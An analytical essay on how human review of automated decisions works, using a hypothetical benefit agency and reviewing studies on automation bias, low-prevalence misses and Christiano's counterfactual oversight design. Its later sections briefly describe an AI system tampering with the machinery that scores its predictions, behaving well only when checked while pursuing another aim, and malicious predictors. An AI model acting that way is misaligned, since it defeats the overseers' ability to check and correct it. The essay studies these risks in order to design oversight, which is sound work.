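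The formal class doesn't determine how hard the human's work is. Twenty yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from 2²⁰ options, so in principle the program could replace the series with a single question at the end. But a person can answer twenty questions in a few minutes and could not read a list of more than a million options. Chiodo and colleagues make this point themselves and warn that humans do not behave like abstract oracles.

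They trace failures to five sources: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The list came from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they compared with published research. They matched failures to set-ups mostly on theoretical grounds, so the last column of the table is a reasoned guess about where to look for failures, not a count of observed ones.

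Chiodo and colleagues' main case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, because its programmers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee, who had allegedly been watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, although an operator who can brake and steer has somewhat more power than a person who can only halt a program. Whatever the label, their diagnosis is that the machine, the workflow, the interface and the human all failed, and that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee.

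Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, partly because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing, so that one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But they argue that this makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose an officer answers fifteen questions about a claim, on wages, rent, absences and so on, and the software then wrongly refuses it. The record shows much more about the decision than a single click on "refuse" would, but it may not show which answer, or which computation between answers, led to the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

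That seems too strong. In their model the program is deterministic, so an investigator could rerun it with one recorded answer changed and see whether the refusal became a grant. Chiodo and colleagues do say that the influence of an answer may stay unknown even with a record, and the rerun would fail if the changed answer led to a question that nobody had put to the officer. This problem is serious in long exchanges but looks manageable with three or four questions. The other side of the trade-off is also weaker than it first appears, because the person who is easy to blame for a single decisive action may have had little chance to prevent the harm, as the Uber case shows.

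### What the person is there to do

Even a complete account of causes and questions is not enough to tell whether the human is useful, because that depends on the purpose of including one. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for including a human, each corresponding to a role. The last column below applies their list to Ines and her 10,000 claims out of a million. That column is an inference, since they don't discuss random samples.

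| Role | Purpose | What reviewing a random 1 percent provides |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or a poor fit with the individual's circumstances | Corrections in the sample, and elsewhere only if the agency repairs the system |
| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system breaks down | Little, unless Ines can halt the whole system |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Reasons for claims in the sample |
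| Dignitary | Show respect for the person judged | A human decision for one claimant in a hundred |
| Accountability | Have someone bear responsibility | Someone to answer for the sample |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Everything the role requires |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A delay for one claim in a hundred |
| Warm body | Preserve human jobs | About three jobs |
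| Interface | Help people deal with the software | Almost nothing, since few claimants ever meet her |

A tiny sample completely fills only the stand-in role, so an agency's announcement of random reviews is reason for suspicion if it doesn't say what the agency does with the findings.

The human's role determines what she needs. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the machine reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. If she is there only to absorb blame, her presence is enough. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the intended role, so that an evaluator can check whether the human is equipped for it.

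A human's stated role can also hide another one. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to argue that the machine needs someone to catch its mistakes. They may be right, but a better program might improve accuracy more cheaply, and the human might even add errors. There is a similar risk when the human's role is to justify decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An agency could therefore have an officer explain a decision to make it look more legitimate, even if her reasons have nothing to do with how the software decided.

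### Where random review fits

Baum and Laux do not classify review by lottery, but their definitions can be applied to it. Suppose Ines's 1 percent of claims wait for her signature while the software settles the rest by itself. She is not in the loop for the process as a whole, because it makes 990,000 effective decisions a year without her. She is not on the loop either, because that would require the process to produce a decision by default every time, and the 10,000 selected claims stay undecided until she acts.

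The solution is to split the process by the result of the draw, much as a car's driving can be split into lane changes and routes. Ines is in the loop only for selected claims, and nobody is in the loop for the rest unless the agency has a further safeguard. Baum and Laux call a person an "outcome" human in the loop if her contribution was a necessary part of the chain that produced one specific decision, whatever her role in the process generally. Ines meets that definition for 10,000 decisions a year.

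Targeted review needs the same split if marked claims wait for an officer. But a mark depends on something about the claim, so the two groups contain different kinds of cases, whereas with a lottery they differ only by chance. Before the draw, nobody can say which causal description will apply to a given claimant, only that she has a 1 percent chance of a human decision, and the definitions have no term for that chance.

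Suppose the design changes slightly, so that selected refusals go out after an hour unless Ines vetoes them. Every claim now reaches a decision by default, and in some runs she could intervene before it takes effect. The whole process therefore meets the on-the-loop definition, which requires only that an intervention be possible in some run. An agency could truthfully report "a human on the loop" at any review probability above zero, even if it selected one claim in a million.

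If Ines answers after the decision has taken effect, her review is asynchronous correction. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight tasks, classifies its own setting of periodic reviews this way. It predicts that such tasks will become more common as systems grow more autonomous, because reviewers can cover more decisions when they don't have to keep pace with each one. If the agency reopens a wrong refusal on Ines's advice, the household may still get its money. The reopening is most naturally read as a new decision process, and she may be in the loop of that one.

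Somebody also has to set the review probability. A manager exercises anticipatory control if she starts at 1 percent, studies the results and raises the rate for a troubled region, even if she never opens a claim. If she sets the rate once, when the agency buys the software, and no one can change it later, her choice is only part of the design.

Chiodo and colleagues' classes have the same problem. Endpoint action requires exactly one real query, but a program that consults Ines by lottery makes one query in some runs and none in others. Chiodo and colleagues compare the human to the random source that some programs consult, but only to explain why her answers can be unpredictable. Under random review, chance determines whether the program consults her at all. Their preference for many queries per case also conflicts with a fixed budget. The agency could have an officer hastily answer one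 question about every claim, or have Ines work through fifteen questions on a few thousand claims, and a count of queries per case would not show that most claimants in the second design get none.

Visibility also needs to be assessed separately for claimants whose files were reviewed and those whose files were not. If every letter says that "our officers review decisions", 990,000 claimants may wrongly believe that a person looked at their claim, which is skeuomorphic humanity. Describing every decision as automated would be faux automation for the 10,000 claimants whose files Ines studied. The letters are accurate for everyone only if each one says whether the claimant's file was drawn for review.

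### What a full description must state

A description of a human's part in an automated decision must therefore cover at least six things: causal role, timing, share of cases, independence of judgement, authority and visibility. The table lists these for the three officers, with some details about their letters and working habits added for illustration.

| | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
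| Causal role | No refusal goes out without her approval | Refusals go out unless he vetoes them | Selected claims need her signature, and the rest proceed without her |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | In the hour before it takes effect | Before the decision takes effect |
| Share of cases | Every refusal | Every refusal | 1 percent of all claims, chosen by lottery |
| Independence of judgement | Sees only the recommendation | Forms no judgement | Reads the documents before the recommendation |
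| Authority | Can hold back a refusal | Can stop a refusal | Can grant or refuse, and can report faults to the programmers |
| Visibility | Her name is on every letter | No letter mentions him | Each letter states whether an officer examined the claim |

Whether a description is good enough depends on the human's intended role. Ines's column is promising if the agency wants to find faults in its software, but poor if the agency has promised every claimant a human decision.

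## How well do humans check every decision?

Rules on automated decisions often call for someone in Ruth's position, who looks at each case and has the final word. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals that prescribe this role. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects people from bad software, because officials mostly can't do the checking that the rules depend on.

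Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An officer may miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm even though the file contradicts it. According to research that Green cites, training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. London police using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. Officials also override software when they should not. Judges in several American jurisdictions rejected so many recommendations to release defendants that detention rates rose, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

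Green also argues that the rules do harm by making bad software look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld a sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and the court's original worry was that it would. He adds that the rules shift blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

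The claim that human oversight gives false reassurance rests on a handful of cases, and nobody knows whether the Wisconsin court would have banned the score if it could not have cited the judges' discretion. Green cites many more studies for his claim that people check decisions badly. But he doesn't pool their results, so an agency can't use his article to estimate how many errors its own officers would miss. The number seems to depend heavily on what the officers know and what they are looking for.

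### Reviewers who know only what the software knows

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a machine's estimates when they are free to change them. They recruited 292 people in Zurich, about half of them students at the technical university ETH. Each participant predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test, using only nine facts about each student, such as region, favourite subject and family background.

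Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so the choice hardly affected the numbers participants saw. By random assignment, 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

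People who couldn't adjust the model's predictions chose the model 66 percent of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if adjusting made no difference.

These participants changed 63 percent of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they didn't focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 60 percent of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of the better estimates. Their corrections to the worst estimates were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles against 11.3. In the full paper, participants adjusted the model's estimates about as often as the human ones but by less, so automation bias showed up only in the size of the changes. *Putting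 a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, instead reports that they adjusted the model's estimates less often.

An extra error of 0.6 percentiles is small, about 3 percent of the average. The participants' failure to find the large errors matters more for a benefit office, but the experiment's design made it nearly inevitable. The model's estimate is far off when a student's profile is misleading, and the participants had only that profile to go on, so they had no way to learn that a particular student was unusually good at maths. The experiment is a fair test of an officer who rereads the software's own inputs, but a much weaker test of one who gathers new information, such as by ringing the employer.

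### Does better software make people careless?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the reviewer's incentives. Suppose the effort of checking a recommendation is worth a tenth of what an officer gains from a correct decision. She will check only if the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. If the software is wrong in 15 percent of cases and she can't tell which, she checks every case and, in the simplest version of the model, catches every mistake. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 5 percent, she stops checking and all those errors get through, so the better software leads to worse decisions. The results recover only when the software becomes almost perfect.

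To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications. They had to decide which applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured the skills of real people, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions of it, and the instructions told those with AI how accurate their version was. Recruiters judged four applications without AI, then eight for practice with feedback, then the 32 that counted, without feedback. The results cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. For each version, the table gives the recruiters' accuracy and time as the average without AI plus that version's estimated effect.

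| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| Worse AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a clearly significant difference. The evidence for the headline claim that they also made better decisions is weak. The two groups' yes-or-no accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was close to significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

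Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that repeating the experiment would reproduce the accuracy gap, but is more optimistic about the effect on time. He points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions told one group that its AI had been performing "very well" and the other that it had been performing "well", and this wording may itself have made people more or less careful. Collins rightly thinks the comparison with the AI alone matters more. The better AI would have been correct in 85 percent of cases, while the recruiters who used it were correct in 74 percent, so they would have been more accurate if they had approved everything unread.

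That result does not fit well with the idea that reviewers simply accept what the software recommends. Recruiters who had been told that their AI was right more than 99 percent of the time still departed from about 15 percent of its recommendations. But they judged mathematical ability from a CV less well than the software did, whereas in the theoretical model, effort leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua's data do support the claim that people look less hard when they think the software is good. Whether looking harder would improve their decisions depends on the information available to them.

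### When there is little to find

Even a reviewer who can recognise every error may miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first measured this effect by having people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, people missed 30 percent of the targets instead of 7 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

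Such professionals search for very rare things. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Inattention seems to explain many misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute the misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

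The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people went through short bursts of searches in which targets were common, and were told after each answer whether they were right. They then found more of the rare targets, but also reported more targets that weren't there.

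Suppose an officer checks all 10,000 of an office's decisions and misses errors at Wolfe's rates. If the software is wrong half the time, she catches 4,650 of the 5,000 errors, or about one for every two files she reads. After an upgrade that leaves 1 percent of decisions wrong, she catches 70 of the 100 errors, or about one for every 143 files. Claimants are still much better off after the upgrade, with 30 remaining errors instead of 350. But the officer now adds very little, mostly because there are fewer errors to find and only partly because her attention has slipped. Even at her old miss rate, she would have to read 108 files for each error she caught.

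She can also do damage by overturning decisions that were right. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, and let f be the share of its right decisions that the reviewer mistakenly reverses. With d as the detection rate, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, checking every yes-or-no decision improves accuracy only if

d × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose the officer reverses 1 percent of right decisions. Before the upgrade, she would spoil 50 decisions and correct 4,650. After it, she would spoil 99 and correct only 70, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without her. At the imaginary agency, where 3 percent of decisions are wrong and d is 80 percent, reviewers do net harm if they reverse more than about one right decision in 40. As software improves, e falls, so reviewers have to be increasingly careful not to reverse right decisions, at a time when d may also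 be falling.

This is also why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. A flawless officer at the agency would disagree with the algorithm in 3 of every 100 cases, so if the agency set her a target of 10 overrides per 100, at least 7 would be mistakes. Even so, Green notes that data-protection guidance in Europe and Britain treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated.

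Wolfe's miss rates come from people searching images, whereas welfare officers check documents. An officer whose checklist makes her compare each payslip with the wage record may be less likely to lose focus than someone scanning an image for a shape. The exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to welfare offices, but boredom probably affects clerks as well as radiologists.

### Reviewers who caught the software's mistakes

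The best evidence on the other side comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from government records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

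The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the software should have displayed and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

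Workers clearly used the tool. They still investigated about 45 percent of referrals overall, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. They did not follow the tool blindly, but mistaken labels reduced investigations only modestly. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

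Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the rest, so the home visits supported the workers' suspicions. When the label should have been mandatory, workers investigated about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Overstated scores below the top of the scale had little effect on their decisions.

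A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the same software would have computed with correct inputs. The study doesn't show whether workers could spot a case in which the model itself was mistaken. Because the study used old records, De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not vary the working conditions one at a time. They think it mattered that the workers had heard the call themselves, could open the county's records and see the correct history, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the software existed. The Zurich participants had neither of the first two advantages and little of the last.

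Michigan's fraud findings had an error rate of 93 percent when MiDAS worked alone and 44 percent when a person took part, but human review probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the software proposed 100 findings, 93 of them wrong, and reviewers let the 7 correct ones through. An error rate of 44 percent would mean that only 5 or 6 wrong findings also got through, so reviewers would have stopped about 94 percent of the wrong ones. Nothing in the experiments suggests that ordinary staff check so well, so the two groups of cases probably weren't comparable. Even with a person involved, nearly half the people accused of fraud were innocent of it, in a system where errors were common.

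### What a smaller caseload would change

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list what must be in place before a person can oversee an AI system. The relevant information must reach her, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help at that moment. Their framework grew out of a research seminar, and they have tried it as a planning tool on cases such as hiring and insulin delivery. They haven't tested whether organisations that follow it catch more errors. Still, it sorts the evidence well. The people in Zurich never had the information, and the searchers in Wolfe's laboratory had it in front of them but overlooked it. The information reaches Ruth, but she gives each refusal two seconds and gets no further than that first step.

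The most direct benefit of a smaller caseload is more time for each case. The ten officers who could give each of a million claims one minute could instead give each of 10,000 claims 100 minutes. A small team could also work without the productivity targets that, as Gaube and colleagues warn, reward people for quickly accepting whatever the AI produces. But extra time alone does little. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took 50 percent longer with the worse AI and were about as accurate as the AI alone, and slowing people down in Wolfe's experiments didn't help them find rare targets. The 100 minutes help if the officer uses them to find information that the software didn't have.

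A smaller caseload makes it practical to gather such independent information, because a few officers can phone 10,000 employers in a year but not a million. The agency still has to give them access to the original records and permission to contact people, and decide what they see first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice affected the verdicts. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion. Ines could do that for every claim she draws.

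Having the software explain more is a weaker remedy. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, which can write a fluent justification for every refusal. It would be rash to assume that people can resist a better-written justification more easily.

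The effect on skill is harder to predict. The Allegheny workers had learned to read raw records before they had a score to use. Three officers who share 10,000 claims a year would get plenty of practice, but their colleagues would no longer decide any claims, and in a few years the agency might struggle to replace the three.

Officers get better feedback only if the agency arranges it. Neither the Zurich participants nor Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned during the scored rounds whether they had been right, and officers often don't either. If Ruth approves a wrong refusal and the claimant never appeals, she will count it as a success. With 10,000 claims instead of a million, the agency could look up six months later whether the claimant had really been working, or have a second officer decide some files without seeing the first one's answer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template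 to a hiring system with two overseers, they identified a risk that it would be unclear which overseer was responsible for what. The agency could also mix in test cases with known answers, which would both provide feedback and make errors less rare.

Without such additions, errors are as rare in a random sample as in the whole million claims, at 3 percent. Each of the three officers would see about 100 wrong decisions among 3,300 files in a year, or two a week. In a targeted review of the marked claims, they would see an error in every eighth or ninth file, which would help them stay attentive. An agency that measures its detection rate on marked claims may therefore overestimate the rate for a random sample.

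A reviewer's authority to change a decision doesn't depend on how many cases she reads. The Allegheny workers could override a score before anyone visited the family, though they needed a supervisor's consent to override the highest scores. An officer who may only attach a note to the file cannot correct a wrongly refused claim, whether she reads every claim or one in a hundred. If the fault is in the code, she also needs a programmer who is obliged to respond to her.

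## Can a system consult a human rarely and predict the answer otherwise?

Ines's careful reviews help claimants outside her sample only if someone uses her findings to repair the software. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed extending her judgement to them more directly, by having the software predict what she would have said about each claim and act on the prediction.

### What happens to a selected case

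Any agency that selects cases by lottery also has to decide when to review them. If Ines reviews a claim before the decision takes effect, the household has to wait for her, but if she reviews it a month later, a wrongly refused household has already missed a month's rent.

The agency can treat the reviewing officer's answer as binding or merely record it. Recording is enough for comparing the software with a careful officer, and she can take her time. But if she finds that a claim was wrongly refused and the agency only records her answer, it knowingly leaves the error in place, which would be hard to explain to the claimant.

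The agency must also choose whether to tell the officer why a case reached her. Errors are about four times as common among marked claims as among randomly drawn ones, so an officer who knows the source knows how suspicious to be. If the agency mixes the two groups and hides the source, she will examine both in the same way and her results will be easier to compare. However, she can use the reason for a mark to decide where to look. One compromise is to reveal the reason only after she has given a first answer.

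These choices are mostly independent. The system holds Ines's claims until she signs them, her answer is binding, and she knows the claims were chosen at random. In Christiano's design, the human may answer long after the decision, and the answer serves mainly as data.

### The counterfactual loop, step by step

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Christiano's blog on AI control, presents the design as a fourth option besides having a human in, on or out of the loop. Each time the system needs human feedback, it goes through these steps:

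1. It makes a random draw with a small chance of selecting the case. Christiano's example is 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000.
2. If the draw selects the case, it gives a human the relevant context and asks for an answer.
3. Whether or not the draw selects the case, it predicts the answer that a human would eventually give if consulted.
4. It acts on that prediction as though a human had given the answer.

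The prediction can decide even a case selected for human review. A claimant whose file goes to an officer may still get a predicted decision, as other claimants do, and the officer's answer may arrive three months later. That answer has not decided the claim, but it can show whether the prediction was right and improve later predictions.

If the agency consulted a human on 0.001 percent of its 1,000,000 claims, it would hold ten consultations a year, and its three officers' 5,000 hours would allow 500 hours for each. One officer could spend days visiting employers and reading medical records, or a panel of five could argue about a single claim for a week. Christiano notes that any group could play the human's part, even a whole democracy in an extreme case, because the answer can take so long. The software would then predict the panel's considered verdict, which is a much better target than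 one of Ruth's two-second approvals.

Christiano argues that predicting what a panel would have said about a claim it never reviewed is the same task as ordinary forecasting, as long as the system can't foresee whether the draw will select that claim. The system has to answer the question "If the draw selects this claim, what will the panel say?", and any useful predictor can handle questions of that form.

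Christiano argues for sometimes consulting a human even if the system's predictions are good, partly because a real consultation gives the system a concrete event to predict. A more capable predictor might not need one, and could work from an instruction such as "Predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you." He gives two other reasons for keeping the probability of consultation above zero.

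The human reviewer needs practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. Christiano considers this a weak requirement. It applies to the person and not to each machine, so someone who oversees thousands of machines could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a month.

The system also needs data to predict the answers. A sophisticated system might need very few direct answers because it can learn from other evidence. If someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the person would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may have to consult people regularly. If the agency used a weak system, ten claims a year would be far too few, because at a 3 percent error rate they would include a wrong decision only about once every three years. The example of 0.001 percent makes sense only for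 a system that can already predict the panel's answers well.

### Does every failure have one of two causes?

Christiano claims that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from something that human oversight would also have missed. (A nearby sentence on the Arbital page has an apparent slip. It says that the system will not do anything it thinks a human "is OK with", where he must mean "is not OK with".)

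When the software wrongly refuses a claim, either the panel would have refused it too, so consulting the panel wouldn't have helped, or the software predicted the panel wrongly. These two cases seem to cover every wrongful refusal, which is close to true by definition. They only identify the cause of each failure, so a system that fails constantly could still fit this description.

The claim also depends on what "human oversight" means. If the panel had rung the employer, it would have learned that the claimant's second job ended in March, but the software has only the file. Christiano's division counts this as a predictor failure, although modelling the panel better would not reveal when the job ended. The design partly addresses this problem, because human feedback can be more than yes or no. If the software predicts that the panel would say "ring the employer first", it can arrange the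 call and then predict again. This would identify which calls to make, though the agency would have to pay for a lot of them.

Repeated errors are another difficulty. An officer who reads many refusals may notice by the tenth file that the software counts some wages twice, but a panel that sees only one such file may find nothing odd about it. If the software predicts the panel's view of each claim separately, it can approve the same mistake thousands of times. The panel would indeed have missed the mistake, but an ordinary officer with a stack of files would have caught it.

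Christiano claims less for weak predictors. The system may make errors that a human would have caught, but differences between its preferences and the human's won't cause it to fail. This matters for a system that might otherwise pursue a badly chosen goal. It would do little for self-employed claimants whose circumstances the software consistently misreads, because they would get the same letters if the agency had decided to be strict with the self-employed.

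He also proposes a test that he would accept even for autonomous weapons. The context of some decisions is recorded, people deliberate about them at length, and their conclusions are compared with the machine's predictions and with a hurried human's. The agency could give a panel 300 old files and compare its verdicts with the software's predictions and with Ruth's approvals. If the software came closer, the argument for keeping Ruth would be much weaker. The software would have more difficulty outperforming Ines.

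*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to collect data for predicting slow judgements. The researchers gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who estimated quantities or judged whether politicians' statements were true, first within 15 or 30 seconds and then with several more minutes to reconsider. The slow judgements were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected, and the researchers could hardly distinguish real differences between people from noise. They concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing such predictions. An agency that copied Christiano's test would need cases in which deliberation often changes the answer, because otherwise a system that had learned only people's first impressions would pass.

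### A lottery added to ordinary machine learning

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, describes the design in more familiar terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). An oracle here is an AI that answers questions, whereas Chiodo and colleagues used the word for the human. Dai lists four ingredients:

- **Supervised training.** The system learns by comparing its predictions with the answers that people gave.
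- **Independent answers.** The people who supply those answers are not influenced by the predictions.
- **Online learning.** The system keeps learning while it is in use.
- **Random selection.** Chance decides which cases become training cases.

The second ingredient prevents self-fulfilling predictions. If the panel sees "refuse" on the screen before opening the file, automation bias may lead it to refuse, and the system will count a refusal it influenced as evidence that its prediction was right.

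In Christiano's version, the system acts on its prediction even when it consults the panel, which makes it difficult to keep the panel's answer independent. By the time the panel meets, the claimant may have lost her flat or won an appeal. To preserve independence, the agency would have to show the panel the file as it stood on the day of the decision, but this would withhold some of the best evidence that the decision was wrong.

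Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* gives Christiano's case for choosing training cases at random. Developers normally label some examples, train a system on them and then put it to work. The examples can go out of date or contain accidental patterns. If all the seasonal workers in the training files happened to be students, the software might treat every seasonal worker as a student. In Christiano's design, any live case can become a training case, and the draw happens only after the system has decided. If the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it learns from and the ones it handles alone. He infers that a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

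That inference holds for average behaviour, but a handful of selected cases may not include every kind of claim. Christiano considers the scheme overkill for most purposes and close to what developers already do when they keep labelling live data. He studies it mainly to learn whether supervised learning could still work for extremely powerful systems.

Dai says that random selection leaves several safety problems unsolved. The most practical one for an agency is that the system may fail in unfamiliar cases. If a new law changes who counts as a carer, a system that keeps learning can adjust eventually, but it may perform very badly until it does. Another problem is that an imperfect model of a person might behave like a human with different values. Training could also produce a system that predicts well in every case anyone has checked while pursuing some other aim.

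In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objected that the machinery that scores the predictions is part of the physical world, so a capable enough system could try to tamper with it. Dai later added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind about whether supervised training rules this out. Another commenter imagined several organisations running such oracles with separate lotteries. When one organisation withholds its prediction to get an answer unaffected by predictions, the others' predictions still affect the world. Something similar could happen if a tax office and a benefit agency both relied on predictions and read each other's decisions. The panel's supposedly independent answer about a benefit claim might then rest on a tax ruling that the benefit software had influenced.

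### Harm between consultations

If the software mishandles one kind of claim and only a consultation would reveal the mistake, about 1/p claims of that kind go through, on average, before anyone looks at one. That is 100 claims when p is 1 percent and 100,000 when p is 0.001 percent. If 100 foster carers with seasonal jobs apply each year, an officer would first see one of their claims after about a year at the higher rate and after about a thousand years at the lower one.

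In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano distinguishes two ways prediction errors can cause serious trouble. The system may keep making bad predictions in situations that people rarely or never check, or a few bad predictions may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He considers the first problem more fundamental.

*An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting a human's answers. There is time to ask an actual human only one of those questions. A day counts as bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The problem is to determine how many bad days people must expect before the system has learned enough.

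Christiano measures errors in bits. A predictor loses one extra bit, compared with a good one, if it gave the human's actual answer half the probability that the good predictor did. He assumes that the system will lose at most 10 extra bits in total on the questions people check, however many they check, because it learns from its mistakes. On a bad day its expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one extra bit. A question picked at random captures on average only a 100,000th of that. The number of bad days can therefore reach

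10 ÷ (1/100,000) = 1,000,000,

or more than 2,700 years.

The system does much better if it keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about how the human answers and, each day, asks the question on which their predictions differ most. Each answer counts against the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. If at least one in a thousand of the hypotheses is good enough, Christiano says, standard techniques limit the damage to about 1,000 bad days, or less than three years. He doubts that any method can guarantee fewer, because there might be a thousand equally likely hypotheses that are each wrong on a different question.

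These are worst-case figures under a very strict standard. An agency that makes 30,000 wrong decisions a year already makes some every day and continues to operate. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than either figure, but the better result requires an explicit list of hypotheses. A large neural network provides no such list, and Christiano did not know how to extend the result to predictors in general.

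### Asking when predictors disagree

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano prefers to use a person's attention on the cases most likely to be informative rather than on cases drawn at random. Kumar (2016) describes one of his examples in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute. A phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call, which it has never done before, and sends a record of the episode to a human evaluator because it can't determine whether the alert was welcome. The institute had recommended a $50,000 grant for his project on counterfactual oversight, and the project summary lists "incorrectly predicting the human operator" as a danger he had to address.

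*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes a procedure for doing this. Several predictors forecast the human's answer to each question as it arrives. If the ones with good records roughly agree, the system uses their consensus. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, uses that answer and updates each predictor's score.

The procedure uses only questions that come up naturally, because if the system could search freely for the most disputed question, a malicious predictor might create a dispute over a bizarre question that would be harmful to ask a person. Under the proposed rule, a malicious predictor can only wait for a suitable question to come up.

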